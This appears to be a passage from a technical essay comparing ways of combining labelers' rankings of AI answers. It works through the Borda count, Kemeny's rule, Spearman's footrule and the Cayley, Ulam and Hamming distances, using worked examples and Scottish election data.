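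In the seven-labeler example, A gets 4 votes against B and 5 against C, for a score of 9. B gets 3 + 5 = 8, and C gets 2 + 2 = 4. Each item could have won 14 votes, so the average share is 64 percent for A, 57 percent for B and 29 percent for C. An item's share is the chance that a randomly picked labeler prefers it to another randomly picked item.

Kemeny's rule and the Borda count therefore use the same pairwise votes. As Risse (2005) puts it in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the Borda count measures the support for each item, while Kemeny's rule measures the support for each whole ranking.

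The pairwise form also limits how far the two can diverge. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every other item, so its average share is above 50 percent, while a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other item, averages below 50 percent. The Borda count therefore always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser. Since the shares of all items average 50 percent, it also never puts a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, report a 2019 result that no other system of points for ranks is sure to keep a Condorcet loser out of first place. A similar limit holds when there is no Condorcet winner. According to *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022), Kemeny's rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser, and the Borda count always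 ranks Kemeny's first item above Kemeny's last.

### Ranks as measurements of strength

Under the gap formula, a labeler who reports BCA in effect casts two votes for B over A, because B is two places above A. A labeler who reports ABC casts only one vote for A over B. The value judgment built into squaring is therefore that ranks are evenly spaced measurements, and the Borda count uses the number of places separating two items to measure how strongly a labeler prefers one to the other.

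The items in a ranking may not be evenly spaced. One labeler may report ABC because A and B are both good and C is dangerous, and another because A is excellent and B and C are equally mediocre. The Borda count gives B one point from each labeler.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends inferring strength of preference from rank. In his example, 45 percent of voters rank x above z above y, and 55 percent rank y above x above z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, x gets 245 points and y gets 210. If the 45 percent move z to the bottom, y rises to 255 points and overtakes x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. This violates Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, which requires the collective order of two items to depend only on how each person orders those two. Maskin thinks the condition is too strict, because the position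 of z is evidence of how strongly voters prefer x to y or y to x. If an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the three items, the expected difference in value between x and y is larger when z lies between them.

For example, if three values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the lowest is 1/4 on average, the middle one 1/2 and the highest 3/4. The expected difference between the highest and the lowest is twice the difference between neighbors, as the Borda count assumes. With other distributions, the first difference is still larger than the second, but not necessarily twice as large. If most answers are about equally good and a few are terrible, the step down to last place is much larger than the other steps.

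Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition so that the collective order of x and y may also depend on how many items each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with several others that nearly all common voting rules satisfy.

### Adding a near-copy

Maskin's argument applies only when an observer cannot tell the items apart in advance, so it fails if two of them are known to be almost the same. Suppose five labelers compare two answers, and three prefer A to B. The developer then adds C, a slightly worse version of B, and all five labelers rank it directly below B. The reports are now three ABC and two BCA, as in the five-labeler example. The rank sums are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, so B is the Borda winner. The total squared rank distance from the reports is 10 for BAC and 12 for ABC.

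No labeler has changed their mind about A and B, and C, an inferior copy of B, has no chance of winning. But A gets 60 percent of the votes against each of the others, while B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, which raises its average to 70.

Three of the five labelers reported exactly ABC, so ABC is the median ranking under every distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The squared rank distance violates that inequality, so the Borda count, which minimizes the total squared distance, can override an outright majority.

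More copies can overturn larger majorities. If labelers put k copies directly below B, those who prefer A place it one rank above B, but those who prefer B place it k + 1 ranks above A. When 75 percent prefer A, three copies are enough to make B win, because 25 × 4 is more than 75, and when 90 percent prefer A, B needs nine copies.

A copy helps the original only if labelers agree that the copy is slightly worse. If they are as likely to put C just above B as just below it, B's average share in the first example is only 45 percent, and A stays ahead. A model that produces several similar answers to one prompt can supply such copies without anyone intending it, so this also matters for training reward models.

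The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, did not think it a fatal defect that added options can change the Borda result. He saw the Borda count as a rough measure of strength of preference that each new option refines, so the result should be expected to change now and then. That is a good reply when the new options are really different from the old ones, but a near-copy of B does not refine the measure, because it adds a point of comparison almost identical to B. If we know that C resembles B, we have no reason to think that the labelers who report BCA prefer B to A more strongly than they did before C was added.

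### Broad support and majorities

If C is a different answer, the same five reports can support B. All five labelers rank B first or second, but two rank A last. B's average rank is 1.6 and A's is 1.8. Someone who wants an answer acceptable to as many people as possible may well prefer B, and this breadth of support is the most common argument for the Borda count.

However, squaring rank differences does not always favor compromise. If one labeler reports ABC and another CBA, all three items have an average rank of 2, and all six possible rankings have a total squared rank distance of 8 from the two reports. The method therefore does not favor B, even though B is the only item that neither labeler ranks last.

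A supporter of Condorcet's principle will object that three of the five labelers put A first and would choose it over B in a direct vote. Farnoud and colleagues show that giving more points to first place does not solve the problem. Suppose that a bare majority of an odd number n of labelers reports ABC and the rest report BCA. If the three ranks earn s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, B overtakes A as soon as n is larger than

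(2s₁ − s₂ − s₃) / (s₂ − s₃).

For the Borda count this number is 3, so five labelers are enough. With 10 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the number is 19. Among 21 labelers, A would get 110 points and B 111. Only a system that gives second and third place the same number of points avoids the problem altogether, and such a system ignores everything below first place.

A defender of squaring can answer that the two labelers who put A last have more at stake. This argument is more convincing the better ranks measure strength of preference.

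Goto and Nakada study two of the rules that use Borda scores and always elect a Condorcet winner. The Baldwin rule removes the item with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores for the remaining items, and repeats. The Nanson rule does the same but removes every item at or below the average score. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average score, whichever items remain, so neither rule can remove it while it has opponents. In the five-labeler example, both rules remove C first, and A then beats B by 3 to 2. The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used these rules, though Marquette gave them up in 1933 because counting was complicated and expensive.

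### Young's axioms

Another argument for the Borda count does not mention strength of preference. Young (1974), in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, proved that it is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four conditions, which Goto and Nakada restate:

- **Neutrality**, as in Young and Levenglick's theorem.
- **Consistency**, which is reinforcement for winners. If two groups share at least one winner, the combined group's winners are exactly the shared ones.
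- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one labeler, that labeler's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation.** If every pairwise vote is a tie, all items tie.

Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a closely related theorem for whole rankings in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (1981). Their version allows individual labelers to have cyclic preferences, because the Borda count can be computed from pairwise choices alone.

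An outline for three items shows why the result holds. Cancellation and consistency imply that the winners depend only on the pairwise margins, for much the same reason as in Young and Levenglick's theorem. In the three-labeler cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB), neutrality makes all three items win. By consistency, adding these three labelers to any other group cannot change that group's winners. A cycle of equal margins therefore has no effect, and once it is removed, the remaining margins depend only on the Borda scores. Faithfulness then ensures that items with high scores win, rather than those with low scores.

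Consistency is the condition that conflicts with Condorcet's principle. When ACB and CAB join the three-labeler cycle, the Borda count leaves A and C tied, although C is the Condorcet winner. Maskin calls consistency a very strong condition. Young showed in 1975 that if a rule treats all voters alike and all items alike, consistency already forces it to give points for ranks. Maskin's own theorem uses a much weaker condition, which is that if several groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its first item must also come first for all of them together. In exchange, his theorem relies on the modified independence condition, and therefore on counting the items ranked between the two being compared.

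### Saari's symmetry argument

Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, starts by asking which reports should cancel each other out. Two labelers who report ABC and CBA disagree about every pair, so he thinks they should have no influence together. He says the same of three labelers who report ABC, BCA and CAB, because each item is first once, second once and last once. Among systems that give points for ranks, only the Borda count produces a tie in both cases. Pairwise majority votes also tie for the two labelers, but they form a cycle for the three.

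Suppose six new labelers join the five in the example, and two report ACB, two CBA and two BAC. Each item is first, second and last equally often among the six, so by Saari's reasoning they should not change the result. They add 12 to each rank sum, and the Borda order is still BAC. But A, which had beaten B 3 to 2, now loses to B 6 to 5, and B becomes the Condorcet winner.

Saari proves that for three items every disagreement between the Borda count and the pairwise majorities comes from a cyclic part of this kind. In the original five-labeler example, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by −1 (that is, A beats C by 1). The average of these three margins is 5/3. After subtracting it from each, B beats A by 2/3, A beats C by 8/3, and B beats C by 10/3. B's margin over C now equals its margin over A plus A's margin over C, and the margins give the Borda order BAC. Zwicker (1991),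 in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, obtained the same split with a method that electrical engineers use to analyze currents in a circuit, and Saari (2000), in *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes*, extended the analysis to any number of items.

Saari concludes that the cyclic part is a defect of pairwise voting and that a Condorcet winner who is not also the Borda winner is suspect. He argues, as he and Merlin also do against Kemeny's rule, that one cannot tell from pairwise votes whether each person's preferences are consistent. But the Borda count needs only the same pairwise votes, so it ignores this information too. It differs only in treating an evenly balanced cycle as a tie between the items.

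Risse accepts, at least for the purposes of this dispute, that reversed pairs should cancel, but not that cyclic triples should. Removing ABC, BCA and CAB takes away two votes for A over B and only one for B over A, with the same imbalance for the other two pairs. The triple is therefore neutral only if what matters is the ranks of items rather than how many people prefer one item to another. By treating it as neutral, Saari assumes the view of ranks that his argument is supposed to establish. Risse suggests a weaker requirement, that a set of reports should cancel if it contains equal numbers of votes for each side of every pair. Both the Borda count and Kemeny's rule meet this requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

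Risse believes that supporters of Condorcet have no better argument against Borda, and that both methods are reasonable for combining rankings. The choice then depends on what the result is for. If a developer wants a score for each answer, average rank is a natural one, unless the list has many near-copies. If the developer wants an order that contradicts as few of the labelers' pairwise preferences as possible, squaring the rank differences gives some of those preferences extra weight that the rankings only weakly support.

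## Adding rank differences with Spearman's footrule

The footrule uses the same rank differences as the rho distance but adds them up without squaring, so an item that moves four places adds 4 instead of 16. If item x has rank r(x) in one ranking and s(x) in the other,

footrule = sum of |r(x) − s(x)| over all items x.

From ABC to BCA, A moves two places and B and C move one each, so the footrule is 4. Absolute differences between numbers satisfy the triangle inequality, and so do sums of them, so the footrule is a distance in the strict sense without taking a square root.

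| Reported ranking | Rank differences for A, B, C, D, E | Footrule | Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ABCED | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BCDEA | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 4 |
| EBCDA | 4, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 8 | 7 |
| EDCBA | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 12 | 10 |

BCDEA and EBCDA show the main difference between the footrule and Kendall's distance. Compared with ABCDE, BCDEA drops A to last place and reverses four pairs, while EBCDA exchanges A and E and reverses seven. The footrule is 8 in both cases, because the one-place shifts of B, C, D and E in BCDEA add up to as much as E's four-place move in EBCDA. Someone who sees those one-place shifts as side effects of A's fall will think the footrule too harsh on BCDEA. The average footrule between ABCDE and a random ranking of the same items is also 8.

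Several short moves count as much as one long move of the same total length. CABDE and BADCE are both at distance 4 from ABCDE, whereas squaring the rank differences puts CABDE farther away.

### Changes to the shortlist

Chen, Li and Feng (2012) build each rank difference from single steps between neighboring places in *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings*. An item that steps from second place to third drops out of the top two, and another item must replace it. The footrule is therefore twice the sum of the number of items that drop out of first place, the number that drop out of the top two, and so on down the list.

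In both BCDEA and EBCDA, A drops out of the top one, two, three and four, and no other item drops out of any of them. These four losses give a footrule of 8. In EDCBA, B also drops out of the top two and the top three, and these two extra losses bring the footrule to 12.

The footrule is thus a natural choice for a developer who will show users a shortlist but has not decided its length. It weights every possible length equally, and the order within a shortlist matters only because it determines which items appear in shorter ones.

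The footrule assigns the same distance to some very different errors. With three items, BCA, CAB and CBA are all 4 from ABC. With five, DEABC is 12 from ABCDE, as far as the full reversal, although it keeps four of the ten pairs in the right order. *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities* (Hadjicostas and Monico, 2015) gives the general condition for the maximum. With an even number of items, the footrule is largest whenever the top and bottom halves of the list swap places, whatever the order within each half.

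The footrule can also work against compromise. If one labeler reports ABC and another CBA, those two rankings tie for the smallest total distance, 4, and the other four each total 6. Both labelers put B second, so any ranking that puts it elsewhere moves it away from both reports. Under Kendall's distance and the squared rank distance, all six rankings tie.

### Cook and Seiford's assignment method

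An item's contribution to the total footrule depends only on its own place, not on how the other items are arranged. Cook and Seiford used this fact in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, where they also derived their distance from axioms. They tabulate how much each item would contribute in each place, then choose one place per item to minimize the total. This is an assignment problem, which also arises when a manager has to divide jobs among workers at the lowest total cost.

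In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), five labelers rank A second and two rank it first. Putting A first adds 5 to the total distance, putting it second adds 2, and putting it third adds 5 + 4 = 9. The same calculation for B and C gives the rest of the table.

| Item | Cost in first place | Cost in second place | Cost in third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8 |
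| C | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The rank differences for BAC add up to 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, and those for ABC add up to 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. The other totals are 20 for ACB and CAB, 22 for BCA and 24 for CBA. The consensus is therefore BAC, which puts B first, although A is the Condorcet winner and both Kemeny's rule and the Borda count put A first.

A would add less to the total distance than B in first place. But in second place, where most labelers put A, A adds only 2 while B adds 5. This larger difference makes the total smaller with B first and A second.

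The footrule gives this result because of the two labelers who report CAB. They prefer A to B, and without them A would have no majority. Yet their ranking is a distance of 4 from both ABC and BAC, so they don't affect the choice between the two. They put A second and B third, and moving either item from second place to first takes it one place further from where they put it. The choice therefore depends on the other labelers, three of whom put B first and two of whom put A first. Between ABC and BAC, the footrule always favors whichever of A and B has more first places.

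The same reasoning applies further down a longer list. If a footrule median puts two items at places p and p + 1, then at least as many labelers must have the upper item in their top p as have the lower one there. It makes no difference how far below place p the other labelers put either item. The Borda count includes that distance, which is why B's two last places put it behind A.

For twenty items, the table has only 400 entries. Standard methods solve the assignment problem in a number of steps that grows roughly as the number of items to the power 2.5 (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001, *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*). Kemeny's rule can't use such a table, because under Kendall's distance the amount that putting B second adds to the total depends on which item is above it.

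### Majorities and median ranks

Aubin and colleagues prove that the footrule median can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Their profile is the same as the seven-labeler example except that one report is BCA instead of BAC. A still beats both B and C by 4 to 3, and the footrule median is still BAC. Their proof also covers the rho distance and other distances that raise the rank differences to some power, add them up and take the corresponding root.

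An item can lose under the footrule even if most labelers put it first. Suppose five labelers report ABC, three report CBA and three report CAB. Six of the eleven put C first, but ABC has the smallest total distance from the reported rankings, 24, while CAB and CBA have 26 each. C loses because the six disagree about the order of A and B, so no single ranking matches all of theirs, while the other five agree on the whole ranking.

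In the five-labeler example (three ABC, two BCA), ABC has a total footrule distance of 8 and BAC has 10, so the footrule median puts A first, while the Borda count puts B first. Adding more near-copies of B directly below it would not change the footrule result, because three of the five labelers would still agree on one ranking, and a ranking shared by a majority is the median under every distance.

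A voting rule is monotone if a winner cannot lose because someone has moved it up. Aubin and colleagues list the footrule median as monotone, but their proof shows only that if one labeler moves the winner up one place, the old median ranking still has the smallest total, possibly tied with others. In the eleven-labeler profile, suppose one labeler changes CBA to CAB, which moves A up. This brings the labeler's report 2 closer to CAB but no closer to ABC, so ABC and CAB now tie at 24. If a second labeler makes the same change, CAB falls to 22 while ABC stays at 24. C then replaces A as the sole winner, even though two labelers ranked A higher and nobody ranked it lower.

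Bucklin's rule elects the item with the lowest median rank. Aubin and colleagues show that it minimizes the total absolute difference if the consensus may be any list of numbers. But a ranking has to use each place exactly once, and this restriction can change the winner. With squared differences, which lead to average ranks, the restriction does not change the winner.

In their example, two labelers report ABCD, two DBCA and one CBAD. All five rank B second, so its median rank is 2, the best of the four. B also has the best average rank, and a majority prefers it to each other item. Yet the footrule median is ABCD, with a total distance of 16, and no ranking with B first has a total below 20. This result accurately reflects where the labelers put B, but it is hard to defend as a way of choosing the best answer, because it puts A first even though A has a median rank of 3 and two labelers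 put it last.

### The Diaconis and Graham inequalities

Persi Diaconis and Ron Graham proved in 1977 that, for any two rankings,

Kendall + Cayley ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × Kendall,

where the Cayley distance is the fewest exchanges of any two items, neighbors or not, that turn one ranking into the other.

The footrule is at most twice the Kendall distance, which is the minimum number of swaps of neighbors needed to turn one ranking into the other. Each swap moves two items by one place each, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule.

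Hadjicostas and Monico describe the usual proof of the lower bound as quite involved, but a construction by Duchin and Tapp gives a shorter one. It turns one ranking into another by repeatedly exchanging two items: the highest item that has to move up, and the lowest item above it that has to move down. Every item between them is already in its final place, so the exchange moves both toward their final places without overshooting. If the two are k places apart, the exchange reduces the footrule by 2k, and it can be done in 2k − 1 swaps of neighbors. Repeating this until the rankings match shows that the Kendall distance is at most the footrule minus the number of exchanges. The number of exchanges is at least the Cayley distance, so the footrule is at least the sum of the Kendall and Cayley distances.

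EBCDA requires only one exchange, of A and E, so its Cayley distance is 1. A and E are four places apart, so the footrule is 8 and the Kendall distance is 7. The lower bound is 7 + 1 = 8, equal to the footrule, and the upper bound is 14. For BCDEA, the Kendall and Cayley distances are both 4, so both bounds equal 8.

All five test errors meet the lower bound exactly. Mathematicians call rankings with this property shallow. Archer, Geary and Laudone (2024) show in *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations* that a full reversal is always shallow. Hadjicostas and Monico found that the share of rankings that are shallow approaches zero as lists get longer. DEABC is not shallow, since its Kendall distance of 6 and Cayley distance of 4 add up to less than its footrule of 12. It meets the upper bound, as does any ranking in which no three items are in completely reversed order.

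### Approximating Kemeny's rule

The inequalities let the footrule median stand in for the Kemeny ranking when the latter is too hard to compute. Dwork and colleagues wanted to combine the results of several search engines, where there are few rankings but a great many pages. Because the inequalities hold for each report, they also hold for totals, which gives a chain of three steps:

- The footrule median's total Kendall distance is at most its total footrule.
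- Its total footrule is at most that of the Kemeny ranking, since the footrule median has the smallest.
- The Kemeny ranking's total footrule is at most twice its total Kendall distance.

So the footrule median's total Kendall distance is at most twice the minimum. For the seven labelers, the four numbers in the chain are 8, 12, 14 and 14.

A factor of two can be a very weak guarantee. In this example the minimum is 7, so the bound allows any total up to 14 and excludes none of the six rankings, since the worst, CBA, totals exactly 14. The bound is informative only when the labelers largely agree, so that the minimum is small. Even a much tighter bound would not settle the winner here, since BAC's total is only 1 above the minimum.

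Dwork and colleagues offer a remedy they call local Kemenization, which swaps neighboring items in any proposed ranking whenever a majority prefers the lower one. It turns BAC into ABC, because four of the seven labelers prefer A to B. The result always puts the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. It may not be a Kemeny ranking, but it is easy to compute even for long lists.

### Scottish elections

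Constructed examples show that the footrule and Kendall's distance can disagree, but not how often they do. Duchin and Tapp compared them on 1,070 ward elections for Scottish councils, held in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, each with 3 to 14 candidates. For each election they looked for the center, the cast ballot with the smallest total distance to all the others. They call their positional measure the "Borda distance", but for complete rankings it is half the footrule, so its median is the footrule median, not the Borda order.

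The two distances gave the same center in 74.6 percent of the elections. To describe an electorate with two camps, Duchin and Tapp also looked for the best pair of centers, counting only each ballot's distance to the nearer one. Both centers matched in 73.5 percent of the elections. When they used a faster approximate method to divide the voters into two blocs, the choice of distance changed the bloc of only about 4 percent of ballots on average.

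These figures may understate agreement about winners, because two centers can have the same first candidate and differ lower down. In the 2017 election in Pentland Hills, a ward of Edinburgh, several variants of the method produced second centers that all began with the same two Scottish National Party candidates but differed after that.

Other features of the data probably make it easier for different distances to give the same center. Only ballots that someone cast could be centers, and many Scottish voters list just a few candidates. In Pentland Hills the average ballot named 3.2 of the seven candidates, and the most common ballot, with 1,342 of 11,315 votes, named only the two Conservatives. Two distances can give the same short ballot as the center even if they would lead to different orderings of all seven candidates. When labelers rank every response, the centers can differ in more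 ways. Even in Scotland, the center depended on the distance in about 270 elections.

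## Counting repairs with the Cayley, Ulam and Hamming distances

The footrule measures how far items have moved. Three other common distances ignore this and count repairs instead, each with its own idea of what one repair is:

- The Cayley distance, which appears in the Diaconis and Graham inequalities, counts exchanges of any two items.
- The Ulam distance is the fewest items that must be taken out and put back elsewhere to turn one ranking into the other.
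- The Hamming distance is the number of items whose rank differs between the two rankings.

A swap of neighbors is both an exchange and a move of one item, so the Cayley and Ulam distances never exceed the Kendall distance.

Engineers use the same distances to design error-correcting codes. Abiad, Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation codes via spectral graph theory*, point out that the choice of distance determines which errors the code is designed to handle. One scheme for flash memory stores data as the order of the charge levels in a group of cells. If one cell leaks charge, it drops to a lower place and the other cells keep their order, which counts as a single Ulam repair. The choice of distance for labelers' rankings also depends on what kind of mistake or disagreement should count as a single repair.

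### A worked example

Suppose a labeler reports CADBE instead of ABCDE. Only E has the right rank, so the Hamming distance is 4.

For the Cayley distance, we ask which item is in each item's proper place. C is in A's place, D is in C's, B is in D's and A is in B's, which closes a cycle of four items. E is in its own place and forms a cycle by itself. The formula is

Cayley distance = number of items − number of cycles,

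which gives 5 − 2 = 3. To see why it works, note that exchanging two items in the same cycle splits that cycle in two, while exchanging items from different cycles merges them. Cunha, Nascimento and Mary (2024), in *The Swap Median and Swap Closest Problems are NP-complete for Three Permutations*, use this fact to derive the formula. Each exchange changes the number of cycles by exactly one. Identical rankings have one cycle per item, so getting from two cycles to five takes at least three exchanges. Three are also enough, because putting an item in its proper place always splits a cycle. Exchanging C and A gives ACDBE, exchanging C and B gives ABDCE, and exchanging D and C gives ABCDE.

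For the Ulam distance, the items that stay where they are must already be in the right order relative to each other. The most that can stay is therefore the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of items (not necessarily neighbors) that appear in the same order in both rankings. Hence

Ulam distance = number of items − length of the longest common subsequence.

You can find this length by hand by going through CADBE from left to right and noting, for each item, the length of the longest correctly ordered list that ends with it. C and A get 1. D gets 2 because it can follow C or A, and B gets 2 because it can follow A. E gets 3. Three of the five items can stay, so the distance is 2.

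The three items that stay could be CDE, ADE or ABE, so the Ulam distance gives the number of misplaced items without identifying them. Bai, Fomin and colleagues (2026) note in *Clustering Permutations under the Ulam Metric* that long rankings can have an enormous number of longest common subsequences.

### Reversals and fallen items

| Reported ranking | Cayley | Ulam | Hamming | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
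| BACDE | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ABCED | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BCDEA | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| EBCDA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| EDCBA | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Average random ranking | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4 | 5 |

Under the Cayley distance, the full reversal EDCBA is closer to ABCDE than BCDEA is, although BCDEA only moves A from first place to last. Two exchanges undo the reversal, A with E and B with D. In BCDEA, all five items have the wrong rank and form a single cycle, so it takes four exchanges to restore ABCDE. Each puts one item in its correct place, except the last, which puts two. No ranking of five items is farther away, while the full reversal is closer to ABCDE than the average random ranking is. With 100 items, undoing a reversal takes 50 exchanges, while undoing the move of one item from first place to last takes 99.

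The Hamming distance also puts BCDEA farther away than the reversal, because the reversal leaves C in the middle.

The Ulam distance gives the opposite result. BCDEA needs one move and EDCBA needs four, the maximum for five items. DEABC, which is as far from ABCDE as the full reversal under the footrule, needs only two. But under the Ulam distance, A's fall from first to last counts as no worse than a swap of two neighbors. Bai and colleagues observe that rankings at Ulam distance 1 can disagree on an unlimited number of pairs. In a list of 100, for example, moving the first item to last place reverses 99 pairs.

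### Relabeling the places

The Cayley and Hamming distances both treat an exchange of the first and last items as no worse than an exchange of the first two, because they stay the same if we relabel the places. All the usual distances stay the same if we rename the items, but according to Chatterjee and Diaconis, only Cayley and Hamming, of the six in common use, have both symmetries. This property is called two-sided invariance, or bi-invariance.

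Relabeling the places means rearranging both rankings in the same way. For example, if we swap the second and last items in both ABCDE and BACDE, we get AECDB and BECDA. If we then swap the names B and E, we get ABCDE and EBCDA. Neither step changes the Cayley or Hamming distance between the two rankings, so BACDE and EBCDA are equally far from ABCDE.

Under such a distance, "first" and "last" are only labels, and no two places count as adjacent. *Asymptotic correlations of metrics on the symmetric groups* explains that a distance with this symmetry depends only on the lengths of the cycles.

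This 2011 paper's reason is that renaming and relabeling together can turn any departure from a ranking into any other with the same cycle lengths. According to Abiad and colleagues, a cycle of two or more items adds its full length to the Hamming distance and one less than its length to the Cayley distance. EDCBA has two cycles of two items, so its Hamming distance is 2 + 2 = 4 and its Cayley distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

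The Ulam distance ignores how far an item moved for a different reason. Removing an item and reinserting it anywhere counts as one repair. The distance still depends on the order of the places, so it distinguishes BACDE from EBCDA.

Someone who wants a fair compromise between rankings can hardly treat the positions as interchangeable names, because a labeler who ranks answers cares which one is first.

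### The three-labeler cycle

When three labelers report ABC, BCA and CAB, the three distances give three different results.

| Proposed ranking | Cayley total | Ulam total | Hamming total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA or CAB (reported) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| ACB, BAC or CBA (not reported) | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The Cayley medians are exactly the three rankings that nobody reported. Each exchange changes the number of cycles by one, so rankings divide into an even class and an odd class, according to the number of exchanges separating them from ABC. With three items, the reported rankings make up the even class and the unreported ones the odd class. Two different rankings are two exchanges apart if they are in the same class and one exchange apart if they are not. Each unreported ranking is therefore 1 from every labeler, and each reported ranking is 2 from two of them.

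This result is strange as a compromise. ACB is the reverse of BCA, so it contradicts one labeler on every pair, and Kemeny's rule rejects all three unreported rankings. But the result makes sense if there is a correct ranking and labelers make mistakes by swapping two answers. One swap per labeler explains all three reports if ACB is correct, whereas if ABC is correct, one labeler made no swaps and the other two made two each.

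Under the Ulam distance, moving one item turns any of the reports into any other, so a reported ranking has a total distance of 2. An unreported ranking is two moves from the report it reverses and one move from each of the other two, for a total of 4. Under the Hamming distance, all six rankings tie at 6. Each item appears once in each place across the reports, so any ranking matches three of the nine reported ranks and misses six.

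The Cayley and Hamming distances do not favor compromise between two opposed labelers either. If one reports ABC and the other CBA, each of those rankings has a total distance to the two reports of 1 under Cayley and 2 under Hamming, while each of the other four rankings has totals of 3 and 5. Under the Ulam distance, all six rankings have a total of 2.

### The seven-labeler example

| Proposed ranking | Cayley total | Ulam total | Hamming total |
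|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| BAC | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| CAB | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| ACB | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| BCA | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| CBA | 10 | 9 | 17 |

If three labelers report BAC, two report ABC and two report CAB, the Cayley and Hamming medians are BAC, and the Ulam median is ABC. The medians differ because of the two labelers who report CAB. Under the Cayley distance, CAB is one exchange from BAC, swapping B and C, but two exchanges from ABC. Under the Ulam distance, CAB is one move from ABC but two from BAC, its reverse.

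With three items, the Ulam distance between two different rankings is 2 if one reverses the other and 1 otherwise. The Ulam median is therefore the ranking with the largest surplus of reports over reports of its reverse. Two labelers report ABC and none report its reverse, CBA, so ABC has a surplus of two. Three report BAC and two report its reverse, CAB, so BAC has a surplus of only one.

### Condorcet winners and moving an item up

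The Cayley and Hamming medians do not put A first in the seven-labeler example, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Aubin and colleagues prove that both medians can fail this way even if the distances are squared or raised to any higher power before adding. They use the same profile as for the footrule, with one of the three BAC reports changed to BCA. BAC is one exchange from each of the five reports that differ from it, and these distances of 1 stay at 1 when raised to a power, while the distances of 2 between ABC and three of the reports grow.

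B at least has the most first places in that profile, but the failure can be worse. Suppose two labelers report ABC, one ACB, two BAC and two CAB. A has the most first places, beats both B and C by 5 to 2, and is never last. Yet BAC is the only median under both distances, with a Cayley total of 6 against 7 for ABC, and a Hamming total of 11 against 12. A is the most common item in both first place, with three labelers, and second place, with four. If places are only names, the four matches in second place are a reason to put A there.

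If every labeler puts the same item first, the Cayley and Hamming medians do too. Aubin and colleagues prove this for Hamming. It also holds for Cayley, because if a proposed ranking puts another item first, swapping that item with the unanimous favorite brings the ranking one swap closer to every labeler's.

They also show that moving the winner up in a report can make it lose under the Hamming distance. Two labelers report ABCDE, two report DCABE, and one reports EDCAB. ABCDE is the median, with a total of 12 against 13 for DCABE. The fifth labeler then moves A up one place, giving EDACB. Now DCABE has a total of 12 and ABCDE has 13, so D replaces A as the winner. The fifth report used to match ABCDE in third place, with C, and now matches DCABE there, with A. The Hamming distance does not take into account that A is now closer to first place.

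The Ulam median has the same defect, as a small change to the seven-labeler example shows. Suppose the two labelers who reported CAB move A to the top and report ACB. Four of the seven now put A first, and A beats B by 4 to 3 and C by 7 to 0. But ACB is one move from BAC, whereas CAB was two moves away, so the total for BAC falls from 6 to 4, while the total for ABC stays at 5. B becomes the winner because two labelers ranked A higher. The Ulam median therefore does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, even one that most labelers put at the top.

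### When each distance is reasonable

These failures matter less if the aim is to correct mistakes and the mistakes are of the kind that the distance counts.

The Cayley distance suits errors in which a labeler mixes up two answers. Suppose labelers read five answers on one screen and type their letters into a form on another. Someone who confuses two of the letters exchanges those answers in the ranking, and the first and last are as easy to confuse as two neighbors, so the number of exchanges is the number of mix-ups. But standard voting rules may not correct such mistakes. Under some models of random error based on the Cayley or Hamming distance, they settle on a wrong ranking however many labelers there are.

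The Cayley distance also has uses where order does not matter. Cunha and colleagues study it for comparing gene arrangements in different genomes. *Exchangeable random permutations with an application to Bayesian graph matching* (2026) uses it for matchings, which pair each node of one network with a node of another. For orderings, the paper instead uses the footrule and Spearman's and Kendall's distances.

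The Hamming distance is reasonable when each place has a separate use and an item one place off is as wrong as an item many places off. For example, if a ranking assigns five answers to five different slots on a form, the distance is the number of slots with the wrong answer, which is also the number of entries someone would have to retype to correct the form.

The Ulam distance suits a careful labeler who badly misjudges one answer. Someone who misreads A and reports BCDEA instead of ABCDE has made one mistake, which the Ulam distance counts once and the Kendall distance counts four times. In *Hardness of Approximation of Rank Aggregation on Ulam Metric*, Azgor, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe one item being displaced while the others keep their order as "a common form of error in rankings". Habib (2026), in *Ulam Median is NP-hard for Four Permutations*, recommends the distance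 when a few items may be far out of place.

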